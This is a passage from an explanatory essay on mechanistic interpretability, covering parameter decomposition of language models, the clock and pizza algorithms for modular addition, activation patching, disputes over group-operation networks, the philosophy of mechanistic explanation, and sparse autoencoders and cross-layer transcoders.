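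Christensen and Smith adapted this to transformers, the architecture of most language models, in which attention alternates with blocks of ordinary hidden units called MLPs. They made a piece's importance depend on the surrounding text. For example, in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the two occurrences of "bank" are not equally relevant to "manager". They tested the method on a two-layer transformer trained on sequences in which a special token appears once somewhere in the middle and once at the end. The network has to repeat the token that followed the first occurrence. It can do this by first recording, at the position of that token, what came before it, and then using this record at the final position to find the token and copy it. The decomposition recovered both steps. Five of the six weight matrices used one piece each. The sixth, which carries the identity of the copied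 token, used 11, probably because one direction is not enough to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

Random removals are mostly mild, so the stochastic version will hardly ever test the few harmful combinations among billions. Bushnaq and colleagues found that in decompositions trained only this way, partially removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces made the outputs worse than random. Their adversarial version adds an optimiser that searches the permitted range for the most damaging multipliers, and it trains the pieces to withstand them. It also adds a penalty for pieces that matter too often.

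### Ten thousand pieces of a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its layers, but not the tables that convert tokens into activations and back. They made 38,912 pieces available, and about 10,000 were in use after training the decomposition. On average, 205 of these matter for each token.

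Many of the pieces have recognisable roles. In the second layer, one piece responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and a third to words about time and place such as "December" and "South". Pieces can also span several attention heads, the attention operations that a transformer runs side by side and that researchers usually study one at a time. In this model, one pair of pieces was responsible for attention to the most recent tokens in several heads, and when the researchers removed the pair's contribution, that attention disappeared from all of those heads.

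With all the pieces switched on, the loss on new text is 2.72, against 2.71 for the original model. With only the pieces judged important on each token, the model is noticeably weaker, with a loss of 2.94, which the original had already reached after about 12 per cent of its training.

The adversarial results are more worrying. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 25 after 160 steps. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would score at most about 10.8, so an adversary can make this model far worse than uniform guessing by removing only supposedly unimportant pieces.

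But perfect resistance may be the wrong goal. Suppose 1,000 idle pieces each add an error, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01, so the errors cancel. An adversary that removes all the negative ones leaves an error of 5, though no reasonable account of the computation would mention any of these pieces. To limit this, the researchers made the adversary in their evaluation use the same multipliers on a whole batch of texts. They admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much resistance is enough.

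They also compared the pieces with transcoders, which are wider substitute layers that imitate a model's MLPs using few active units. When each method used its usual training objective, the pieces lost less accuracy for the same number of active parts. This lead disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the model's final output. The best transcoders raised the loss by only 0.18 in the set-up they were trained for, while the pieces raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every set-up. However, transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised it by around 3 when they instead received each other's slightly wrong outputs. The transcoders had apparently learned to suit one set-up, which is a bad sign if the goal is to describe the original network.

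When given more parts, transcoders used nearly all of them and split broad features into narrower ones. But the decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts (on a stricter count of which parts are in use), whether it had half or four times the original number available.

### Why "her" follows "the princess lost"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces responsible in two ways.

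First they looked for a small set of pieces that predicts "her" when all the others are off. Six were enough. Four of them carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost", where the model makes its prediction. The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With these six pieces alone, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, and they also give the right answer for "The lady lost".

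The six-piece account passes a test that many researchers would accept, but the probability of "her" dropped below 0.0005 when an adversary could partly restore the other pieces. The six pieces promote "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. When the researchers repeated the search with the adversary running, they got 150 pieces, and "her" kept a probability of 0.443 under attack. They traced the two strongest pathways through this larger set and found them nearly the same as before, but did not try to explain the rest.

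Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research that identifies small circuits by switching off the rest of the network. A circuit that scores better than the full model, as this one did, is suspect because it is probably missing whatever made the model less certain.

Still, removing one of the six pieces from the full model changed its top prediction to "his", so the pieces did capture part of how the model works. The small set for "The prince lost" contained pieces that respond in both male and female contexts. Given the princess sentence, that set predicted "his", which suggests that the model defaults to the male pronoun.

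### Changing what a piece writes

If a piece does only one job, it should be possible to change that job without affecting the rest of the network. In the news network, replacing the football piece's output (−1, 2) with (2, 0) makes the network classify football articles as tax, while it classifies articles about tax alone or surgery alone as before.

Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons. They found a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. To make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face, they replaced the piece's u with the direction that stands for the letter "o". The edit worked, with some side effects. They also trained small corrections to the same matrix to produce the same behaviour, using a standard technique called LoRA. A correction trained on 947 examples did better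 than the hand edit, giving the desired letter with less disturbance to other text. One trained on only 10 examples did better than the hand edit on nearby tokens but did more damage to text in general. They say they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) gives a sharper demonstration, using two lines that Python programmers habitually write, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". In a transformer with 12 layers and 85 million parameters (not counting the token tables), Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 pieces involved in completing these lines. Removing the pieces specific to one line erased its abbreviation, with almost no effect on other text. Then they swapped what two matching pieces write and left what they read unchanged. The model now completed "import numpy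 as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions barely changed on most other text. They tried the swap on only two pairs of pieces, and it worked for both. Training had selected the pieces to survive removals but not swaps, so the swaps are better evidence than the removals that the pieces match the model's own mechanisms.

Side effects depend heavily on how one obtains the pieces. Christensen and Smith had earlier decomposed GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, using only two sentences, which said that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. Suppressing one or two directions in the first layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one of the athletes, and the effect seemed confined to that athlete. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that two sentences use only a small part of what a model can represent, so nothing constrains how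 the pieces behave outside that part. When they decomposed their own model on the two Python lines alone, the pieces reproduced both lines correctly, but removing them made the model much worse on unrelated text.

### Part of a model at a time

Vigouroux and Sharkey address this by training on two streams of text. On the inputs of interest, the pieces must reproduce the model's behaviour on their own. On ordinary text, a catch-all matrix holding the rest of the original weights stays switched on, so mechanisms needed only for other text don't require their own pieces. This also reduces computation. When they searched the same 67-million-parameter model only for the pieces that handle CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, the search took about 7 per cent of the computation of the full decomposition and returned 1,638 pieces.

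A model made of only these pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2, and the model often just repeated one word, such as "the" in English. Many of the 1,638 pieces are also used for other text. A few were very specific, including one that responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies a different method, activation-supported decomposition, to a much larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B. The method jointly learns features of the model's activations and pieces of a weight matrix, and pairs each piece with one feature, which determines when the piece is active. It checks whether the active pieces reproduce the matrix's output rather than the model's final output, so it doesn't have to send a training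 signal back through the later layers.

To test whether the pieces made sense, Cao and colleagues gave another language model four texts on which one piece was active and a fifth on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 57 per cent of the time with pieces from the new method and 22 per cent with pieces from adversarial decomposition, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. In an editing test, they removed the pieces that most affected a chosen feature. The effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random pieces. With adversarial decomposition, it was 0.9 times as concentrated, no better than removing random pieces.

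This result is narrower than the size of the model suggests, because Cao and colleagues decomposed only one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, in the attention of layer 17. The only model they decomposed throughout was GPT-2 small, with 72 matrices. They also dropped the conditions that the pieces add up to the original weights and hold up under removal in any combination, because these had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. Their pieces therefore imitate what the matrix does to typical activations, but aren't necessarily the parts it consists of. The poor scores of adversarial decomposition may also partly reflect its settings, since Bushnaq and colleagues warn that it usually needs extensive tuning for each new model.

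### Training a network that is mostly zeros

Developers can also train a network to be easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and forced almost all the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. Under such a strict limit, the news network would not have enough connections to mix three topics in two units. It would do better with a third unit and one connection for each topic.

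The researchers then took simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark, and removed as much of the network as they could without losing the ability to do the task. The circuit left for the quotation marks was very small. One unit detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention operation copies the answer to the end of the text. Deleting this circuit from the full network destroyed the ability. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary networks that predict text equally well.

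Sparse networks like these need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. If the goal is to explain an existing network, somebody also has to show that it works the same way as its readable substitute. Gao and colleagues made a start by training connections between the activations of a sparse network and those of an ordinary one, but their results are preliminary. Others, including Yan and colleagues in 2026, have looked for sparse descriptions of existing weights, though Cao and colleagues consider such methods limited in interpretability.

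### More than one way to take a network apart

If a network consists of certain parts, two runs of the same method should find the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition from different random starting points and compared each piece with its closest match in another run, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The directions the pieces read matched at 0.52 on average, and the directions they write at 0.48. Untrained pieces score about 0.13, so the runs agree far more than chance, but the parts they find are far from identical. Transcoders trained as usual, one layer at a time, reached 0.81. Vigouroux and Sharkey report strong agreement for their two Python lines in the same model, especially in what the pieces read, but two lines are a much narrower target.

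Parameter symmetries alone would not explain the mismatch, because all the runs decomposed the same weights. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that there is no single correct decomposition and that many may be equally faithful. If so, "the model used piece 2359" is like a map reference, which can be accurate and useful even though another grid would give the place a different number. An explanation that relied on there being exactly 150 pieces behind "her" would claim too much. The swap of "np" and "pd" doesn't depend on the decomposition being unique, since anyone can check whether the edited model behaves as predicted.

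The labels given to the pieces are less reliable than the pieces themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a commercial language model, label 10,000 pieces using samples of text on which they mattered. Some labels described only part of what a piece does. For example, the labels for two pieces left out that they respond mostly near the very start of a text. Even with perfect labels, the diagrams of the princess sentence would show how strongly one piece influenced another, but not the rule that connects them. One cannot calculate the model's output from such a diagram, and Bushnaq and colleagues accept that this makes their explanations incomplete.

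The other limit is the amount of compute the method needs. The network that predicts which pieces matter has eight layers, each much wider than those of the model being explained. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times the 67 million it helps to explain.

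## Building and testing a mechanistic explanation in a small network

A mechanistic explanation has to include the rule that connects the parts, which the diagrams of the princess sentence lacked. In a small enough network, researchers can state this rule in full and check it against the network's numbers.

### Parts, activities and organisation

Philosophers of science have applied the idea of a mechanism mostly to biology and neuroscience. In their account, a mechanism consists of parts, their activities, and the way these are organised to produce whatever needs explaining. For example, the heart moves blood around the body because its chambers contract and its valves open in only one direction. Someone who knew every part but thought the valves faced the other way could not explain why blood leaves through the arteries.

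Rabiza applies this account to neural networks and quotes its slogan, "explaining why by explaining how". The parts of a mechanism are often mechanisms themselves, so one could keep asking how each part works. In practice, explanations stop at whatever people in the field find unproblematic, which for neural networks is usually multiplication and addition.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to give a refutable causal chain with no gaps, and they add two further requirements. The explanation must be about the network itself rather than the software around it, such as the program that picks a word from a language model's probabilities. The parts it names must also be real, not fictions that happen to predict well.

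*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, because the parts acquire their roles in training and programmers do not usually anticipate those roles. One of its examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If you write "phone" on a paper label and stick it on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A heatmap would highlight the label but not explain why it counted for more than the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found units that respond to both images and written text, which explains the mistake and lets us predict others like it.

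The procedure has four steps, which researchers usually repeat many times:

- **Decompose:** break the behaviour down into smaller tasks that could produce it together.
- **Localise:** assign each task to a part of the network that might perform it.
- **Intervene:** change that part and see whether the behaviour changes as expected.
- **Recompose:** build the behaviour up again from the parts.

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, but Méloux and colleagues point out that nobody has a systematic way of choosing which algorithms to look for.

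### Curve detectors set by hand

Cammarata and colleagues completed this procedure for the curve detectors of the image classifier InceptionV1. The circuit, which Kästner and Crook describe in detail, spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Cammarata's team sorted the units in these layers into families according to the images that activate them most, and followed the connections from the curve detectors back to the input. They found a simple algorithm in which early units detect edges at a particular angle, later ones combine these edges into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves.

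The "curve detectors" might still have been detecting only a few familiar curved objects. To rule this out, the researchers tested them on artificial curves, and they responded whatever the curves' colour or fill. One of the researchers then set the weights of an empty network by hand, following the algorithm. This network responded to test images much as the original did.

Kästner and Crook regard rebuilding the circuit as a severe test, meaning one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. Similar responses alone would not be enough to support the hypothesis, as the exclusive-or networks showed. But the researchers had read the algorithm off the original network's weights, and a serious misreading would probably have shown up when they tried to implement it.

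### Adding on a clock face

The best-known complete example is a network that does addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from zero when they reach 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it got only these pairs right. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. The network must have learned some way of adding, and Nanda and colleagues worked out what it was.

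The network's method resembles adding hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock because adding hours means adding angles, and a full turn makes no difference. The network similarly arranges the numbers from 0 to 112 around several circles at once. Each circle has a frequency k, which places the number a at the angle 2πka/113. Consecutive numbers are next to each other on the circle when k = 1, and each step covers twice that angle when k = 2.

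If we write w for 2πk/113, the computation on each circle goes like this:

1. The embedding, which converts input tokens into activations, turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and the hidden units combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle. They do so by two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
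3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)). Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each candidate, this takes only a weighted sum.

The network then adds up the results from all its circles:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), where p is 113 and the sum runs over the frequencies k

For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1, its highest value. For a wrong answer, the cosines vary from circle to circle and partly cancel.

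A reader can check this by hand with p = 5 and frequencies 1 and 2. The correct answer to 3 + 4 is then 2, because 7 − 5 = 2.

| Candidate c | a + b − c | Cosine for k = 1 | Cosine for k = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

A single circle would give the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. With 113 numbers and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and the numbers on either side of it 0.998. The trained network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

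### Testing the clock account

Nanda and colleagues first looked for regularities in the embedding. Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a mixture of waves, and a list without a pattern would need all 56 possible frequencies. Only six frequencies are notably large in the embedding, and the rest of the network makes significant use of only five of them.

They then compared the weights with the steps of the algorithm. The weights that turn hidden units into scores consist almost entirely of the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, as step 3 requires. Combining the hidden units' values using these weights gives approximately the sine and cosine of w(a + b), as step 2 requires. These account for 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the combined values. The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the final scores.

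Patterns like these could be by-products of some other method, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly raised the loss, but removing any other frequency did not. When they blocked everything the hidden units pass on as sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

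Of the network's 512 hidden units, 433 each closely follow a simple formula with one frequency. Replacing the activations of all 433 with values calculated from these formulas raised the loss by 3 per cent and did not affect accuracy.

Some of the replacements improved the network. Keeping only the five frequencies in the scores reduced the loss by 70 per cent. This is good evidence that the clock method is enough for the task. It also means that the explanation leaves out something the network computes, though this may be little more than noise, since the network does better without it.

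The clock account also helped to explain the delayed success. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each stage of training. They found that it only memorised answers during the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built the clock until about pass 9,400, while its performance on new pairs remained poor. Performance jumped only when the network shed its memorised answers.

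This took a great deal of manual work on one small network, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge. It also depended on looking for the right patterns. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes how researchers studying networks that multiply modulo a prime had arranged the numbers in the order that suits addition. With the numbers in that order, they found waves of every frequency and concluded that multiplication works differently from addition and is less interpretable.

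Multiplication becomes addition if we write numbers as powers of the same number. Modulo 5, for example, 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³ (because 2³ is 8, which leaves a remainder of 3), so 4 × 3 is 2⁵, or 32, which leaves a remainder of 2. When we arrange the numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to be adding exponents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanations theory-laden because they depend in this way on the concepts the researcher brings to them.

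### A second way to add

An explanation that is right about one network can be wrong about a very similar one. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and, in some of them, fixed the attention so that it did not depend on the input. One of these networks also arranged the numbers in circles and added correctly, but it did not use the clock method. That method requires multiplying cosines and sines that depend on different inputs, and attention can help with this only when it varies with the input.

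The network finds the midpoint between the two numbers on a circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. All pairs with the same sum on the clock have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from the line. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the lines divide the circle into slices.

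The method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoints between 1 and 7 and between 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. Its accuracy was 32.8 per cent with only one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

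The Pizza formula for the score on one circle is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)). The second factor is the clock formula. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the scores depend on the difference between a and b, which has no effect in the clock method, so the scores can be used to tell the two methods apart. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. Without the Pizza formula, someone might have accepted 75 per cent as a reasonable fit to a noisy network.

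When Zhong and colleagues varied the attention from fixed to normal, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp point, which came later in wider networks. Some networks may mix the two, and many used neither. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clear circles. Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of the others for later.

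So Nanda and colleagues may be right about their own network, but we can't assume that other networks add the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) has since claimed that such networks share a more abstract algorithm. If they do, how many different methods we count depends partly on how much detail we use to describe them.

### Copying an activation from one run to another

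Ablation can show that a part matters, but it is less informative about what the part contributes. Activation patching tests a more specific idea. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, illustrate it with two prompts for a language model:

1. Run the model on the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and record its activations. The model continues with "Paris".
2. Run it on the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The model continues with "Rome".
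3. Run the target prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one position in the text with the activation recorded there in the source run.

To measure the effect, we need a number F that is higher the more the model favours the source answer. It could be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, define the effect of patching part k essentially as follows:

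Δ(k) = F(target run with part k patched) − F(target run)

If F is −4 in the target run and 1 in the patched run, Δ(k) is 5, and the model now prefers "Paris". Lincroft and colleagues demonstrated this result by copying the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower" into the Colosseum run.

A positive result shows that the copied activation was enough to shift the output, given everything else in the target run. This is evidence of causation, not just correlation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include such interventions in their definition of representation. They hold that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information, and copying activations across can make the network respond to one input as if it were another.

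However, a positive result does not prove that the patched part computed the Eiffel Tower's location, because the part may only pass on what earlier layers computed. Copying the embeddings of the whole source prompt would also produce "Paris", but this amounts to changing the prompt.

The result also doesn't show what the activation represents. It could be "Paris", "France" or "the Eiffel Tower", any of which would explain the change. When Lincroft and colleagues looked up which words were closest to the activation at "Tower", "France" came first and "Paris" third. We could learn more by patching the same activation into prompts that ask about something else, such as the country or its language.

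The clock with five numbers shows how misleading a single patch can be. We designed it so that both of its frequencies matter. The target is 3 + 4, so the answer without patching is 2. In the table, F is the score of the source answer minus the score of the answer 2.

| Frequency copied | Source 1 + 3 (answer 4) | Source 1 + 2 (answer 3) |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 only | Output 4, Δ = 3.62 | Output 2, Δ = 1.38 |
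| k = 2 only | Output 2, Δ = 1.38 | Output 3, Δ = 3.62 |
| Both | Output 4, Δ = 5 | Output 3, Δ = 5 |

Someone who tried only 1 + 3 as the source and looked only at the output would conclude that the first frequency determines the output and the second has no effect. With 1 + 2 as the source, they would conclude the opposite. When the output didn't change, half of the relevant information was in the patched part, but the other half outweighed it. This contradicts Lincroft and colleagues' claim that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere.

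Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of prompts and the method of measuring F can change which parts look important. Patching can also put a network into a state that never occurs with ordinary inputs, and its reaction may reveal little about how it normally works. Several parts with a high Δ may not form a circuit, so researchers should also check that each part is necessary, meaning that the circuit matches the network less well without it.

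### A dispute about shuffling

There are 120 ways to shuffle five objects, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single one of the 120. Mathematicians call a system like this a group, and addition modulo 113 is another example. A network can learn to output the single shuffle that two shuffles combine to make, but two teams disagreed about how it does so.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the clock account to shuffles in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). Turning a clock hand is the same as multiplying its position by a small matrix, and they argued that networks represent shuffles as larger matrices and multiply those. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues reported that the networks instead sort the shuffles into blocks. One block could contain the 24 shuffles that move the first object to third place. Knowing which blocks two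 shuffles belong to narrows down the result of combining them, and enough blocks identify it.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied the same type of network and found a structure that both teams had missed. With four objects, for example, the network's weights contain four points that form the corners of a tetrahedron. Every shuffle of the objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron, which one can describe either by a matrix or by where each corner ends up. The matrices and the blocks are therefore aspects of one structure. With five objects, the network can use five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

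Wu and colleagues also explain how the network selects the right answer. Each candidate answer moves the corners in some way, and the network penalises a candidate most heavily where a moved corner lands on another corner it is compared with. The right answer moves no corners, so each corner coincides only with itself. The network multiplies the penalties for comparing a corner with itself, and only those, by zero.

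To show that their explanation was more than a third competing account, Wu and colleagues turned the explanations into programs that prove a minimum accuracy for a given network. Accuracy can always be measured without understanding the network, by trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. A program that relies on a good explanation can take shortcuts. It also allows for the worst effect of any mismatch between the explanation and the actual weights, so a wrong explanation makes the guarantee weak but not false.

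With the new explanation, the program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks trained on five objects, and it was three times faster than trying every pair. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. For the networks without a strong guarantee, the new explanation may be incomplete, or the allowance for mismatches may be too cautious.

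Lan and colleagues see the dispute as a warning to anyone who wants to rely on such explanations in medicine or finance, because both of the original papers had passed peer review and looked credible. They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms, and gradually develop guidelines for checking explanations.

### When several explanations pass the tests

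One account could accommodate both sides of the dispute about shuffling, but the many explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for one exclusive-or network are harder to reconcile. Philosophers often accept several explanations of the same thing if they serve different purposes or simplify it in different ways. But Méloux and colleagues count explanations as conflicting only if they have the same purpose and simplify in the same way, yet differ in the algorithm they describe or where they place it in the network. They call an explanation identifiable if the tests rule out all such competitors, which the usual tests did not do in their experiments.

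One reply is that the tests were too easy. A circuit passed if it gave the right outputs on its own, which does not show that the whole network depends on it. Nanda and colleagues tested their clock both by removing everything else and by removing the clock itself. Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria.

Méloux and colleagues matched two algorithms to the exclusive-or network, and both passed a test by intervention. Changing the network's internal states altered its output as each algorithm predicted. Stricter tests can rule out some explanations, but they may still leave more than one.

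Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply differently. They believe that a trained network contains its own explanation, which is the computation it performs on its learned representations. On this view, if several explanations pass our tests, that means the tests are too coarse, not that the network works in several ways at once. But they also accept that the best account of this computation depends on what the account is for. Someone who wants to steer a model can use a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour.

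Someone who only needs to predict and control the network can accept several explanations, but anyone who claims that it reached its answer in a particular way has to rule out the alternatives.

### Can a mathematical function be a mechanism?

Some philosophers would object that none of these networks is a mechanism. The heart is a physical object whose parts have a size and a place, whereas a network is a mathematical function. The computer that runs it usually has no physical component for each unit, only a program that multiplies matrices. A strict standard for mechanistic explanation also requires the explanation to include every causally relevant part, and the clock account leaves out chips, memory and voltages.

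Rabiza's first of two answers is that a description of what a network computes already constrains any physical system that runs the computation. A machine that runs the clock algorithm needs enough distinguishable states to represent the angles and has to combine them in the right order. The description is therefore a "mechanism sketch", a mechanistic explanation that deliberately leaves out some physical details. Researchers usually don't need these details to evaluate or improve the network.

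Rabiza's second answer is that computing systems are a special kind of mechanism, which we identify by function rather than material. Their parts can be numbers or strings of digits, as long as the system handles them according to rules. Philosophers already explain Turing machines, imaginary computers that read and write on a tape, by the organised activities of their parts, even if nobody has built one. In his view, a mathematically defined network relates to the computer running it much as a geometrical triangle relates to a triangular object.

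The second answer would also remove a tension in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account. They require explanations to name real, physical entities, but they also describe networks as abstract objects that researchers study by experiment. If the entities can be functional parts, both statements can be true.

The experiments make the objection less worrying. When Nanda and colleagues removed a frequency, they changed numbers in a running program, and the program gave worse answers. That is cause and effect in a physical machine, even though they described it in terms of angles. The strict standard is reasonable when a hardware fault changes the result, as with the flipped bits in Creel's example.

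## Mechanistic explanations of large language models

Nanda and colleagues could explain their clock network through its hidden units because most of them followed a formula with a single frequency. In a language model, superposition makes single units much harder to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network to find features, then describe the mechanism in terms of those features. This method can explain some behaviour of large models, but every such explanation depends on how well the second network finds the features.

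### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations at one point in a model, rewrites them as a long list of features, almost all of them zero, and rebuilds the activations from the few that are left. The network that sorted news articles, which stored three topics in two units p and q, is small enough to show how this works. A sparse autoencoder for it could compute three features:

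- tax = ReLU(0.5 × p)
- football = ReLU((2 × q − p) / 5)
- surgery = ReLU((−2 × q − p) / 5)

It rebuilds p and q by multiplying each feature by a fixed direction and adding the results. The directions are (2, 0) for tax, (−1, 2) for football and (−1, −2) for surgery. An article about football alone has p = −1 and q = 2. Its football feature is 1 and the other two are 0, so the reconstruction is exact.

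Nobody tells the autoencoder what the topics are. Training finds the features and their directions by minimising a loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Here x is the list of activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises feature activations, and λ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and keeping features at zero. Multiplying each activation by the length of its direction prevents the autoencoder from avoiding the penalty by using tiny activations and very long directions. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the most active features.

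An article about both tax and football gives p = 1 and q = 2. The tax feature is 0.5 and the football feature is 0.6, so the autoencoder reconstructs the activations as (0.4, 1.2). It finds the right topics but understates both. The squared error is 1, which is 20 per cent of the squared size of the activations, so a list of sensible features can still miss a good part of what the model represents.

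### Imitating a layer's computation

The features of a sparse autoencoder describe the model's state at one point, but not how a layer turned one state into the next. Transcoders, the substitute layers that imitate a model's MLPs, fill this gap by predicting each MLP's output from its input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a version called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ, it computes:

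- features: a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)
- predicted MLP output: ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

The input x_ℓ comes from the residual stream, the running total of activations that every layer reads and adds to. E and D are matrices of learned weights. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged.

The loss again adds an error term to a penalty, summed over all layers. The penalty for each feature is λ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ), where c is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds hardly more to the loss than a moderately active one. The total penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features.

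The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent. The best transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer research model has 10 million features and an error of 11.5 per cent.

Even the smaller error adds up. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with transcoder features, the most likely next token matched the original model's in only half of the test cases. The test was harder than ordinary text because they had left out tokens that the original model predicted with high confidence.

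### Drawing a graph for one prompt

A substitute that disagrees with the model half the time cannot explain it reliably. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the substitute separately for every prompt they study, and then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the output. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations and its attention patterns.
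2. Replace the MLPs with transcoder features. Wherever the prediction differs from the recorded MLP output, add the difference as an "error node".
3. Fix the attention patterns at their recorded values, along with the factors the model uses to rescale its activations.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
5. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output.
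6. Group features with related meanings by hand.

After step 3, the corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the model, because the error nodes correct any difference by construction. The matching output is therefore no evidence that the substitute works the same way as the model.

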